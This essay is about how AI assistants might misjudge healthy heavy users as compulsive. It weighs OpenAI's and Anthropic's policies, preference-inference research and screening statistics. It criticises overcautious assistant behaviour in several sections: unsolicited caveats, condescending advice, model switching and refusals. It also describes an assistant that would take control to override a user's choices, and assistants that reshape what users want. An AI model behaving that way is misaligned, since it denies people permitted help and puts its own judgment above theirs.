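Suppose a woman sells her house and joins a strict religious community, and her family is horrified. Neither her choice nor her family's reaction is evidence of a disorder. But if she had also hardly slept for two weeks, was talking too fast for anyone to follow, and had alarmed the community itself with her plans, those would be signs of mania. They would be just as worrying if she had sold the house to move nearer to her grandchildren.

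The clause limits what clinicians may call a disorder, but an assistant needs broader guidance because it can be unfairly suspicious of someone without diagnosing anything. For example, it can keep suggesting that the woman talk to her family, or answer every question about the community with a warning.

### OpenAI's rules on emotional reliance

AI companies have written their own rules on when to worry about a user. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the public description of how its models should behave, starts from a commitment to maximize users' autonomy as far as is safe and feasible. To avoid being paternalistic, OpenAI says it prefers to write its rules as guidelines that users can override, even just by the way they talk. Neither users nor developers can override the few rules at what it calls the root level.

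In October 2025, OpenAI added a root-level section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the section discourages language or behavior that could contribute to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if the user sees the assistant as a kind of companion. The notes describe two later updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, that added guidance on teenagers. Neither description mentions relaxing the rule for adults.

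A user therefore can't switch the rule off by saying that they have thought about it and are happy to rely on the assistant. This is less severe than it sounds, because the rule restricts how the assistant behaves, not how much people use it. A contented recluse could still discuss philosophy with ChatGPT every night. There is also good reason for a company not to treat a user's endorsement as permission to make them more isolated, since the company might profit from their isolation.

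*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) distinguishes healthy engagement from concerning patterns, such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of the user's real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of users active in a given week show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. Its criterion resembles functional impairment and rightly leaves out hours of use. It doesn't mention what the user thinks of the attachment.

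How a model applies the words "at the expense of" matters a lot, because people in very different situations might send it much the same messages. A man who had five friends and stopped seeing them after he discovered ChatGPT has plausibly lost something because of it, while a man who has had no close friends for twenty years and is content with that has not.

An example from OpenAI shows the difficulty of responding to an unusual preference. A user says that they like talking to AIs more than to real people. The recommended reply is friendly, but it includes the line "I'm here to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". It adds that people can surprise and challenge the user, and that the user deserves connection with others too. The question of what makes these conversations feel easier or better comes only at the end.

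The final question is the best part of the reply, and it would have been better placed first. The user might be lonely and afraid of people, or might be an autistic person who finds conversation tiring and has just spent all day with colleagues. In the second case the advice would be unnecessary and a little condescending. It would not be an override, because the model hadn't refused any request. But people who prefer solitude have probably heard this advice many times, and they would hear it again whenever they told an assistant what they like.

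ChatGPT also reminds people to take breaks during long sessions. This rule does depend on time, and it can't distinguish Ana from Ben. But a reminder that people can dismiss in a second does little harm to someone who doesn't need it, so it requires much less evidence than a change in the assistant's answers. OpenAI also has a separate reason to pay attention to long conversations: the model may behave worse in them, whether or not the user has difficulty stopping. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says the company was working to strengthen safeguards in such conversations.

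OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and not one that its models should pursue autonomously, partly out of respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom. This counts against letting a model decide that a user's hobby is bad for them. The rule on real-world ties is also a view of the good life, but people can at least read it and argue with it.

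### Anthropic's standard of the user's own values

Anthropic gives endorsement a larger role in the new constitution it published in January 2026, which describes the character and conduct it wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging. People go back to someone like that because they get something valuable from it, not because they feel compelled to. Under the constitution, whether it is fine to rely on Claude depends largely on whether the person would endorse doing so on reflection. A user who asks for a piece of code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it.

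The constitution also lets Claude give emotional support while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally lean towards respecting their autonomy. Ana's request for a practice schedule should be an easy case under these rules.

But the standard is what a person *would* endorse, and Claude usually has to guess what that is. The true-self experiments show how such a guess could go wrong. An assistant trying to serve what Ana would want on reflection might still attribute to her the preferences that its designers, or the people who wrote its training data, think a sensible woman would have. The constitution's warnings against paternalism and moralizing reduce this risk, but a model won't apply them if it mistakes its paternalism for deference to the real Ana.

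Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere faced the same problem in measuring whether Claude was harming its users' autonomy. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a conversation as disempowering to the extent that it gives users false beliefs, leads them to judgments that aren't true to their own values, or leads them to act against those values. The definition doesn't include heavy use, nor does it include emotional attachment or dependence, which the paper calls "amplifying factors" because they may make disempowerment more likely. The researchers add that adults sometimes choose to defer to an authority, and that the study doesn't aim to pathologize this.

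The definition suits people with unusual preferences because it makes the user's own values the standard. But users rarely state their values in a conversation, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as a user handing over decisions that depend on their values. They used Claude Opus 4.5 to rate this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe in each conversation that passed an initial screening. The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was the potential to distort a user's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.

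Their dependence scale shows why it is wise to treat dependence only as a risk factor. A user has moderate dependence if they have difficulty functioning without AI, become distressed when it is unavailable and take many problems to it. A blind woman who uses an assistant to read her mail, check her clothes and find the right bus could easily meet this description. She may be more independent than before, and her distress during an outage is no stranger than that of someone whose car won't start.

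Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment was more common in conversations with stronger signs of attachment or dependence, which supports paying some attention to these signs. But the same model rated both from the same transcript, so a conversation that seemed troubling in one respect may have received higher ratings in others.

They also looked for cases in which the harm had actually happened. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted and later regretted them, saying things like "it wasn't me". Regret is better evidence than a stranger's opinion because it comes from the user. But people may also tend to see their true selves in their better moments. If a man sends a drafted message to his ex-girlfriend and she is furious, he may feel that the message wasn't really him. If she had come back, he might have felt that Claude had finally put his feelings into words.

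Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues think this may reveal a conflict between people's short-term preferences and their long-term interests, but say it could also reflect a lasting desire to defer to the assistant. Someone can like an answer at the time without endorsing their reliance on the assistant, so a thumbs-up isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

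### Complaints about ChatGPT

OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2025) that it would route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. From October 3, it instead sent the sensitive parts of some conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant. According to the release notes, ChatGPT would tell users which model was active when they asked.

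Some people who had chosen GPT-4o, an older model that many found warmer, complained on social media that ChatGPT moved them to a different model when they wrote about their feelings. Some said they were not in distress. OpenAI's announcements confirm that it switched models but don't show how many of these users were healthy, and users who were glad of the switch had little reason to post about it.

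OpenAI said it switched users to a different model to give safer answers to people who might be in distress. It can do this without diagnosing them or believing that they secretly want a different model, so the switch is closer to the refusals based on danger than to an override in the sense used here. A user who was only describing a sad film may still feel that ChatGPT has misjudged them.

The strongest evidence that restrictions on ChatGPT made it worse for healthy users comes from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. In an October 14, 2025 post quoted in HODL FM's *OpenAI strengthens ChatGPT's mental health safeguards*, he wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" because of mental health issues, and acknowledged that this had made it less useful or enjoyable for many users who had no mental health problems. Altman could see data that the users who complained couldn't,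 so his statement deserves more weight than theirs. But he gave no numbers, and he was announcing that OpenAI would relax the restrictions, which gave him a reason to emphasize their drawbacks. The restrictions also covered more than remarks about dependence.

OpenAI kept adjusting the tone of its models in 2026. Its March 3 release notes describe an update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced unnecessary dead ends and caveats in response to user feedback. This fits the complaint that ChatGPT had become too cautious, although the notes don't mention mental health or how often the caveats had been a problem.

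### What researchers have measured

Neither these complaints nor OpenAI's published tests show how often ChatGPT misreads users. OpenAI reports that its October 2025 model gave the desired response in 97% of more than 1,000 difficult test conversations that indicated emotional reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. But a model could do well on these tests by encouraging everyone to spend more time with other people. To find out whether the new model does this, OpenAI would also have to test it on users who talk to ChatGPT a lot and are fine.

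In a footnote to the October post, OpenAI acknowledges that its system must tolerate some false positives to find a useful share of the unsafe conversations, and it compares this to testing for a rare disease. It doesn't say how many false positives there are or what happens to healthy users when the system flags them.

Even experts would find it hard to provide a perfect standard. When clinicians rated whether the model's responses were desirable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. Two people who each approved of half the responses at random would agree 50% of the time, and two who each approved of 80% at random would agree 68% of the time. The clinicians' agreement could therefore be moderately or only slightly better than chance, depending on how many responses they approved of. They were also judging responses, and it may be harder to judge from a transcript whether a user has a problem.

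Sharma and colleagues found that more than 95% of their model's ratings were within one level of human ratings. This is a lenient test for a scale with four levels. A model that rated every conversation as mild would pass it unless the human rater chose severe. The comparison also can't show whether a user acted against their own values, because the human raters had to work from conversations too.

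Other researchers have tested language models on diagnosis, a related but different task. *Patterns vs. Patients* (2025) compared models with mental health professionals at diagnosing personality disorders from people's written accounts of their lives. GPT-4o tended to underpathologize, wrongly classifying cases as healthy ten times. The models also mostly failed to diagnose narcissistic personality disorder, although they identified its severity in the same cases better than the professionals did. A model that avoids an unflattering label may still detect the traits behind it, and those traits may affect its advice.

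Models may also differ in how readily they see a disorder. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) describes this problem in its title. Robert Kendell and colleagues found a similar difference among psychiatrists in a study published in 1971. They showed the same filmed interviews to American and British psychiatrists, and the Americans diagnosed schizophrenia much more readily. If assistants vary in this way, Ana might get a practice schedule from one and a talk about balance from another, and neither would tell her much about herself.

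These studies cover depression and personality disorders, not heavy gaming or unusual hobbies, so they can't establish how often assistants mistake enthusiasm for compulsion. There appears to be no published false-positive rate for that mistake. The complaints make it likely that some healthy users have received unwanted concern, but the share could be one in ten or one in ten thousand.

Researchers could estimate the rate by adapting the true-self experiments. They would write pairs of messages, one about an online game and the other about the cello, from users who spend the same number of hours on the activity, can stop when they want to and have come to no harm. They would then count how often an assistant brought up addiction or suggested cutting down. If it did so in 10% of replies about the game and 5% of those about the cello, about 435 replies of each kind would give an 80% chance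 of detecting the difference. Because every user in the test would be in control, each percentage would also estimate the false-positive rate for that activity. Real users rarely describe themselves so fully, so the researchers should also try shorter messages, such as one in which Ana only asks for five more hours a week.

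## What behavior reveals about what a person wants

If Ana asks for five more hours a week without saying more, an assistant has little evidence besides her request and her playing log. She may value the game highly and choose well, or value it little and choose badly, and the log fits both explanations. Ben's log is identical, so both explanations fit him too. A mathematical result from AI research shows that, without further assumptions, even a complete record of a person's behavior would not be enough to tell which explanation is correct.

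### Separating wants from choices

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes what someone does and tries to work out what they want. They describe a person with two components. The reward function R gives a score to every action in every situation, and represents what the person wants. The planner p turns those wants into behavior, and includes all of the person's good sense, biases and lapses. If π stands for what the person would do in every possible situation, then

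p(R) = π

The observer knows only a person's behavior (π) and has to work out both what the person wants (R) and how they turn those wants into behavior (p). Different combinations of p and R can produce the same π, just as different pairs of numbers can add up to 12.

Behavior alone can't rule out any reward function, because any reward function can be combined with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces π, the person's actual behavior. The combination fits everything the person does. Further observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Speech counts as behavior, so this includes saying "I want to stop" as well as deleting the game.

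Here are five of the combinations that fit Ana's and Ben's log:

| What the player wants | How the player chooses |
|---|---|
| To play the game, very much | Does what best achieves it |
| To do other things | Gives in to whatever is closest |
| Nothing in particular | Plays 35 hours a week regardless |
| Exactly what they do at each moment | Takes the highest-scoring option at that moment |
| Anything except what they do | Takes the lowest-scoring option at that moment |

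The last three are absurd as descriptions of a person, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists normally do, won't rule them out. They are among the simplest, if we measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that can produce the explanation. Any explanation that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behavior, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. A degenerate explanation adds only a few lines to that program, while a realistic one has to add a great deal about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

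One of the degenerate explanations is that people always do exactly what they want. An assistant that preferred simple explanations might therefore conclude that Ben wanted to relapse each time he did.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that realistic explanations are more complex, but they have a firmer result that doesn't depend on this. If we reverse the sign of every reward and make the planner seek low scores instead of high ones, the behavior stays the same and the program gets only slightly longer in any reasonable programming language. The correct explanation of Ana therefore has an opposite that is about equally simple, in which she hates the game and reliably does what she hates.

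Nobody would believe this about Ana. People judge what others want every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how they tend to go wrong. They call these assumptions normative because observation alone can't supply them. The assumptions easily rule out absurd explanations, but they help less in choosing between a strong preference and a compulsion, because people differ more about that. Agreement doesn't prove a judgment right either, since a hundred observers who all thought games were a waste of time might wrongly agree that Ana had a compulsion.

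Knowing how a person reached a decision might help us infer what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls her opponent's bet. She may want the money and be relying on her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is even better. If we could read her decision procedure, we could see whether it used her cards or his manner. With a human player, we would first need to know which brain activity represented the cards, so interpreting a brain scan would also require assumptions.

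These assumptions affect what an assistant does. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider an assistant that tries to maximize a person's reward function and can change the person's behavior. If it thinks the person chooses badly, it can expect to do better by taking control. An assistant with the wrong explanation of Ana would therefore have a reason to stop her playing, and would regard this as helping her.

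### A walk past the doughnut shop

Stronger assumptions make it possible to infer more. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) assumes that people plan sensibly, apart from some random error, but may have false beliefs and may discount the future hyperbolically, as Ben does when he plans on Tuesday to study and then plays on Thursday. Under these assumptions, the paper infers what a person wanted from the route they took.

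A woman goes out for lunch in a neighborhood with a vegetarian cafe and two branches of a doughnut shop. She takes the shortest route to the cafe, but it passes one of the doughnut shops, and she goes in there instead. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she could have gone to the other branch, which was closer. Her route makes more sense if she set out for the cafe, failed to foresee the temptation and gave in to it. If so, she prefers the cafe to the doughnut, but not by enough to walk past the doughnut shop. Another woman with similar tastes foresees the temptation and takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the doughnut shop.

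Assumptions about temptation can reverse the conclusion drawn from counting choices. In another example, someone ate at the doughnut shop twice and took the longer route to the cafe once. A model that accounted for temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that this person preferred the cafe. A model without temptation found a preference for the doughnuts more likely and could explain the trip to the cafe only as random error.

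A probability of 0.59 is not much higher than even odds, and people were divided too. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the person preferred the cafe. The researchers note that most people agreed with their model, but a majority of 27 to 23 is weak support.

People's explanations also depended on what they already knew. In one experiment, participants who had seen earlier trips suggesting that the woman preferred the cafe rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for the doughnut. In another, participants who knew nothing about her history or beliefs more often suggested that she didn't know about the nearer branch or that she liked the other one better.

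The model's crucial assumption is that a person's real preferences are the ones they have before discounting makes the nearest reward look better. If a woman set out for the cafe out of duty, smelled the doughnuts and was glad she changed her mind, the model would still count her lunch as a lapse.

Ben's deletions and the longer route to the cafe are both hard to explain unless the person expects to be tempted. But the walker may enjoy a long walk, or may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed, and Ben may need the space on his computer.

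*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) later proved that people's preferences can sometimes be identified even when they don't decide optimally. It considers people who make yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, and tries to learn how they weigh one kind of mistake against the other. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella is one example. If the forecast were always certain, almost everyone would decide alike, but on days with a 30% chance of rain, people's decisions reveal how much they mind getting wet compared with carrying an umbrella for nothing. The paper also proves that greater uncertainty can make preferences easier to identify. These results assume a particular kind of decision and a particular form of preference, so they don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. Someone with a compulsion may not fit those assumptions.

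### Longer sessions that people enjoy less

Technology companies face a similar problem when they try to learn what users want from how long they use an app. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a host whose guest has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl away.

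In their model, a person scrolling through a feed has an impulsive side and a thoughtful side. When an item appeals to the impulsive side, the person moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the thoughtful side decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to open the app in the first place. The model has four quantities:

- v, the average value of an item to the thoughtful side, until it has had enough;
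- W, what the person could have gained by doing something else in the same time;
- q, the chance after each item that the thoughtful side wants to continue;
- p, the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side.

For anyone who opens the app, the averages are

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The term 1/(1 − q) is the number of items the person wants to see, and p/(1 − p) is the number they see after they have had enough. The table compares two feeds, with invented values of v = 3 and W = 1.

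| | q | p | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed A | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Feed B | 0.8 | 0.83 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

A company that measured only average session length couldn't tell these feeds apart. If it then made feed B more appealing to users' impulsive side, sessions would get longer and the benefit would fall. At 15 items the benefit would reach zero, and beyond that people would stop opening the app. So someone who suddenly quits may have been one of the heaviest users shortly before.

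Kleinberg and colleagues don't conclude that engaging content is bad. They use salad, which a host can safely keep refilling, as an analogy for content that people value and can easily put down. Content that is hard to put down may also be more valuable, in which case engagement and benefit can rise together, at least up to a point. Ana's tournaments may be hard to put down and still well worth her time.

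The model assumes that the thoughtful side's preferences are the person's actual preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues state this openly, but it means that their model can't help anyone decide whether the thoughtful side's preferences should count as the person's actual ones.

Ben doesn't fit the model very well either. In the model, his thoughtful side controls whether he opens the game and knows what usually happens when he does. If the sessions did him more harm than good, he would stay away, but he reinstalls the game every week. To describe him, the model would need a thoughtful side that is too optimistic, or an impulse strong enough to make him reinstall the game. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that being hard to put down is only part of addiction, since models of addictive substances also include how past use changes a person's later responses.

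*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that people have one fixed set of preferences. In its example, a woman with health problems asks an assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. The assistant could know exactly what she wanted on both occasions and still not know which request to follow.

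An assistant can also change what she wants. If its designers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it might learn to soothe her worries about her health until she was happy to eat badly. Carroll and colleagues examined eight rules for dealing with changing preferences and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or made the assistant too cautious to be of much use. They also argue that the mathematics may not determine which rule is right. An assistant that turned a man into a conspiracy theorist and one that taught him to love exercise could have the same formal description, if in both cases he was reluctant at first and glad afterwards.

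### Brown on recommender systems

The philosopher Étienne Brown argues that recommender systems frustrate people's second-order desires, meaning their desires about what to want. These systems choose what people see on social media, mainly by predicting what will engage them. Brown quotes a simplified formula in which a predicted comment counts three times as much as a predicted like, and a predicted share ten times as much. The formula subtracts points for clickbait and low-quality news but has no term for what people wish they watched.

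Someone scrolling through a feed may stop at a video for 12 seconds because they enjoy videos like it, because the opening caught their eye, or because they hate it. They may think such videos are a waste of time. They may not even be watching, because their spouse has started talking to them. The system records 12 seconds in every case and is likely to recommend more videos of the same kind. Brown traces the point to the economist Amartya Sen, who doubted that anyone could infer people's preferences from their choices alone. We can see a smoker light a cigarette without knowing whether he is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed that he bought another pack.

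Brown also cites the experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song in which people could limit their own phone use. 78% of participants, without being paid to, set limits that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Average screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. This is good evidence that many people use their phones more than they would choose to in advance.

The experiment is weaker evidence for Brown's claim that recommender systems work against second-order desires by design. A system that doesn't account for these desires will still satisfy them whenever people want to want what they watch. Showing more tournament videos gives Ana something she endorses but makes quitting harder for Ben. The experiment suggests that this difference matters for a substantial part of people's use, but participants chose to keep the other 84% of their screen time. Some may have wanted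 to cut down further but set lenient limits because they doubted they could keep strict ones.

Brown's criticism is strongest for signals such as viewing time, which people often give without deciding anything. Other behavior reveals more, so a company could give extra weight to a user's decision to set a limit, or to delete the app and stay away for a month.

Brown recommends asking users what they want to see, through surveys, a choice of feeds or a conversation with the recommender system. Many people ignore the controls that platforms already offer, though they might find a conversation easier. Brown also sees a danger in giving people only what they ask for. A BBC journalist realized that she was bisexual partly because Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines. If Netflix had recommended only what she requested, she might have taken longer to find out.

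### The objection to purified preferences

Evans, Kleinberg and their colleagues treat some of a person's behavior as error and the rest as showing the person's real preferences. Economists call this preference purification. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that this approach assumes a rational agent inside each person, trapped in a psychological shell that keeps it from getting what it wants. They say economists take this agent's rationality for granted without explaining how it reasons or arrives at consistent preferences.

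In one experiment, students who had just received a coffee mug valued it at a median of $7.12 when the experimenters offered to buy it back. Other students, who could choose between a mug and money, valued it at $3.12. Both groups would go home with either a mug or cash, so the difference seems irrational. But the difference doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, and there may be no correct value.

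Infante and colleagues also ask readers to imagine an otherwise ordinary man with perfect intelligence, memory and self-control. He walks into a cafeteria where most customers are more likely to take whatever is at the front of the counter. He might do the same, because being drawn to a cream cake he happens to notice is not a mistake in reasoning. If his choice still depends on the display despite his perfect reasoning, removing people's reasoning errors won't reveal a single true preference.

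Some choices are clearly mistakes, such as picking the more expensive of two suppliers that sell identical energy. We can safely assume that people prefer to pay less for the same thing, but we can't assume that they prefer an apple to a chocolate bar, or the cello to video games.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that preference purification doesn't need an inner rational agent. It can rely on structural rationality, which concerns how well a person's attitudes fit together rather than how the person reasons. An economist can then ask what would make the person's preferences consistent, without guessing what a hidden agent would conclude. This avoids the implausible psychology, but preferences can usually be made consistent in more than one way. A student could settle on $3.12 for the mug, $7.12, or something in between.

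The objection is a serious problem for an assistant that tries to predict what Ana would want if she had complete self-control. She has shown no sign of a conflict, apart from missing her free weekends, so the assistant would have to invent a more rational Ana with different tastes. Ben deletes the game himself, so an assistant can discover his wish to quit without imagining a more rational Ben. It still has to decide between that wish and his request to play tonight, and it shouldn't claim that only one of them comes from the real Ben.

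### Ana and Ben by Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how far evidence of such a conflict should change an assistant's opinion. In terms of odds, the rule is

new odds = old odds × P(sign, given a compulsion) / P(sign, given a strong preference)

Suppose that 2% of people who play as much as Ana and Ben have a compulsion and the rest have a strong preference. Suppose also that the assistant learns three things about Ben, one after another. All the numbers are invented.

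| What the assistant learns | Probability if he has a compulsion | Probability if he doesn't | Chance that he has a compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|
| His log is the same as Ana's | Same | Same | 2% |
| He repeatedly deletes and reinstalls the game | 60% | 3% | 29% |
| He says, unprompted, that he wants to stop | 70% | 5% | 85% |

The log doesn't change the odds, because it is equally likely in both cases. The deletions multiply the odds by 20, from 2:98 to 40:98. His wish to stop multiplies them by another 14.

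If the assistant would have known about any deletions and any wish to stop, their absence lowers Ana's probability to about 0.3%. If it sees only playing sessions, it can't conclude anything from seeing no deletions, and her probability stays at 2%.

The 85% figure depends on the two signs being independent, both among people with a compulsion and among people without one. That is doubtful, because one cause can produce both signs in someone who is in full control. A man whose wife hates his gaming may delete the game after every argument, reinstall it when she calms down, and say he really wants to stop. If 40% of the people who repeatedly delete the game without having a compulsion also say they want to stop, compared with 80% of those who have one, Ben's statement only doubles the odds of a compulsion, raising the probability from 29% to 45%.

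The result also depends heavily on how often people without a compulsion delete their games. If 10% of them do so repeatedly, perhaps because of exams, the deletions alone would raise the probability of a compulsion to only 11%. Both signs together would raise it to 63%, even if they were independent.

The invented numbers would be hard to replace with real ones. To find out how many people with a compulsion delete their games, researchers would first have to know who had a compulsion, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that they couldn't learn this from behavior without further assumptions. They might rely on clinical interviews, but clinicians make assumptions too. The calculation is still useful because anyone who disagrees with the answer can point to the number they dispute.

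### Which evidence to trust most

An assistant will rarely have good estimates of these probabilities, but it can still trust some evidence more than other evidence. The best is usually a limit people set for themselves and what they do when they reach it. Setting a limit takes some effort, and people often do it before the temptation begins. Someone who raises the limit every midnight and restores it every morning is probably having trouble stopping. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the difference between how much people want to use an app and how much they do use it indicates how hard the app is to put down. A difference of zero proves little, though, because people who avoid an app altogether never exceed their limit.

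Asking is the next best option, because it is the easiest way to learn people's reasons and gives them a chance to correct the assistant. The assistant should ask about particular occasions, since people use "addicted" loosely. It should also ask in more than one way. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them, and concludes that asking about a preference helps to shape it. The mug experiment suggests one way this could happen to Ana. She might demand a lot to give up her game, but say she would sacrifice much less to take it up if she had never played. If both answers favor the game, the assistant can be more confident that she values it.

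Stability across moods mainly helps rule out a passing urge. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick something unhealthy, even when the delivery time was the same. Ben's plans for next week could depend on whether he has just lost a match. If his plans are the same after a loss and on a quiet morning, they are less likely to come from a passing mood. Stability is weaker evidence than a limit or a careful answer because a compulsion can be stable too, as Carl's is.

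A single expression of regret is the weakest of the four. People often regret free choices only because those choices turned out badly, as happened with the man whose drafted message made his ex-girlfriend furious.

Regret is more informative when it follows a pattern. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies compare how satisfied people are after short and long sessions. In their model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if the impulsive side tends to stay interested for longer than the thoughtful side. An assistant could ask Ben to rate his evenings without mentioning how long he had played. If he consistently rated five-hour evenings worse than one-hour evenings, and kept planning to play for an hour and playing for five, his regret would be much better evidence that he had lost control.

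## What rate of error an assistant could be allowed

Even an assistant that had asked Ben about his evenings and watched him break his own limits could misjudge him, and it would sometimes mistake someone like Ana for someone like Ben. How many of these mistakes its designers should accept depends partly on how it treats people it suspects of having a compulsion. Refusing to help someone needlessly can keep them from what they care about most, whereas asking a needless question is a small nuisance. It also depends on how many users have a compulsion. Doctors face the same problem when they screen patients who seem healthy, and the measures they use also apply to an assistant.

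### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Suppose that an assistant uses a classifier, a program that flags users who seem to have a compulsion. Its accuracy has several measures:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of people with a compulsion whom the classifier flags.
- **Specificity** is the share of people without a compulsion whom it doesn't flag. A specificity of 95% means a false-positive rate of 5%.
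- **Positive predictive value** is the share of the people it flags who really have a compulsion.

Researchers often report only sensitivity and specificity, but anyone deciding what to do about a flagged user needs the predictive value. This also depends on the base rate b, the share of all users who have a compulsion:

predictive value = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

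*Screening for Alcohol Problems* (Stewart and Connors, 2004) shows how a test's predictive value depends on the base rate. Its example is a ten-question test for risky drinking with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 84%. If 100 out of 1,000 patients are risky drinkers, the test identifies 85 of them and wrongly flags 144 other patients, so its predictive value is 37%. If 200 of the patients are risky drinkers, the predictive value rises to 57% with the same sensitivity and specificity.

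### Two published examples

*The diagnostic pitfalls of surveys* (Maraz, Király and Demetrovics, 2015), a commentary on the critique by Billieux and colleagues, applies this reasoning to behavioral addictions. Its example is a test with 99% sensitivity and specificity for a disorder that 1% of people have. Among 10,000 people, the test would identify 99 of the 100 who have the disorder and wrongly flag 99 of the 9,900 who don't. Half of the people who tested positive would not have the disorder, and real questionnaires are usually much less accurate.

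A widely used compulsive buying scale has a sensitivity of 89.8% and a specificity of 85.3%, according to its developers. Maraz and colleagues combined these figures with a base rate of 4.9% from a meta-analysis and found that only 24% of people who score positive would be compulsive buyers. The developers had tested the scale on people who identified themselves as compulsive buyers. Maraz and colleagues point out that the 24% is therefore strictly the chance that someone who scores positive identifies as a compulsive buyer, and that people who call themselves addicted may not have a disorder.

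Their other example is a German questionnaire on internet and computer game addiction, with a sensitivity of 80.5% and a specificity of 82.4%. At the base rate of 2.1% found in a population survey, only 8.9% of the people who screen positive would be addicted.

A specificity of 82.4% can't be right for the German population. *Prevalence of internet addiction in the general population* (Müller, Glaesmer and colleagues, 2014), the source of the 2.1%, used the same questionnaire with the same cut-off of 7 points. At that specificity, the questionnaire would wrongly flag 17.6% of healthy people, so it should have flagged at least 240 of the 1,382 leisure-time internet users in the survey, but it flagged 53. Even if all 53 were healthy, its specificity in this group was about 96%.

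The lower figure probably reflects where researchers measured it. *Treatment Outcomes in Patients with Internet Addiction* (Wölfling, Beutel and colleagues, 2014) reports that it came from patients entering a clinic for behavioral addictions. People who go to such a clinic without an addiction are likely to use the internet heavily and worry about it, so a questionnaire will misclassify them as addicted more often than it would average internet users.

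The survey doesn't establish that 2.1% of Germans were addicted either. That many scored above the cut-off, but the share with an addiction would be the same only if the false positives and missed cases happened to cancel out. Müller and colleagues set the cut-off about two standard deviations above the average score. A cut-off set this way picks out a small percentage of people whatever the questionnaire is about, just as about 2% of people are that far above average in height. The cut-off has some clinical support, since it agreed best with experts' judgments of patients at the clinic. But only 0.1% of the population reached a stricter cut-off of 13.5 points, which had produced no false positives among people seeking treatment. A later study, *A 2-year follow-up analysis of individuals with internet use disorders*, calls internet use pathological only from 13.5 points and describes scores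 from 7 to 13 as hazardous or moderately addictive use.

The predictive value in the population is therefore unknown. Müller and colleagues mention another German survey that found a prevalence of 1%. If that is correct, and if the questionnaire identified 80.5% of the addicted people, about 20 of the 53 had an addiction, which gives a predictive value of 38%. The 8.9% shows what can happen when a condition is rare, but it doesn't measure how well this questionnaire works.

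### A hundred thousand users

Invented numbers make the effect easier to see. Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users who play games heavily, 2% of them have a compulsion, and the assistant's classifier has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

| | Compulsion | No compulsion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 | 6,700 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 | 93,300 |

Only 27% of the users the classifier flags have a compulsion. The company could still truthfully advertise it as about 95% accurate, but a program that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate, because only 2% of users have a compulsion.

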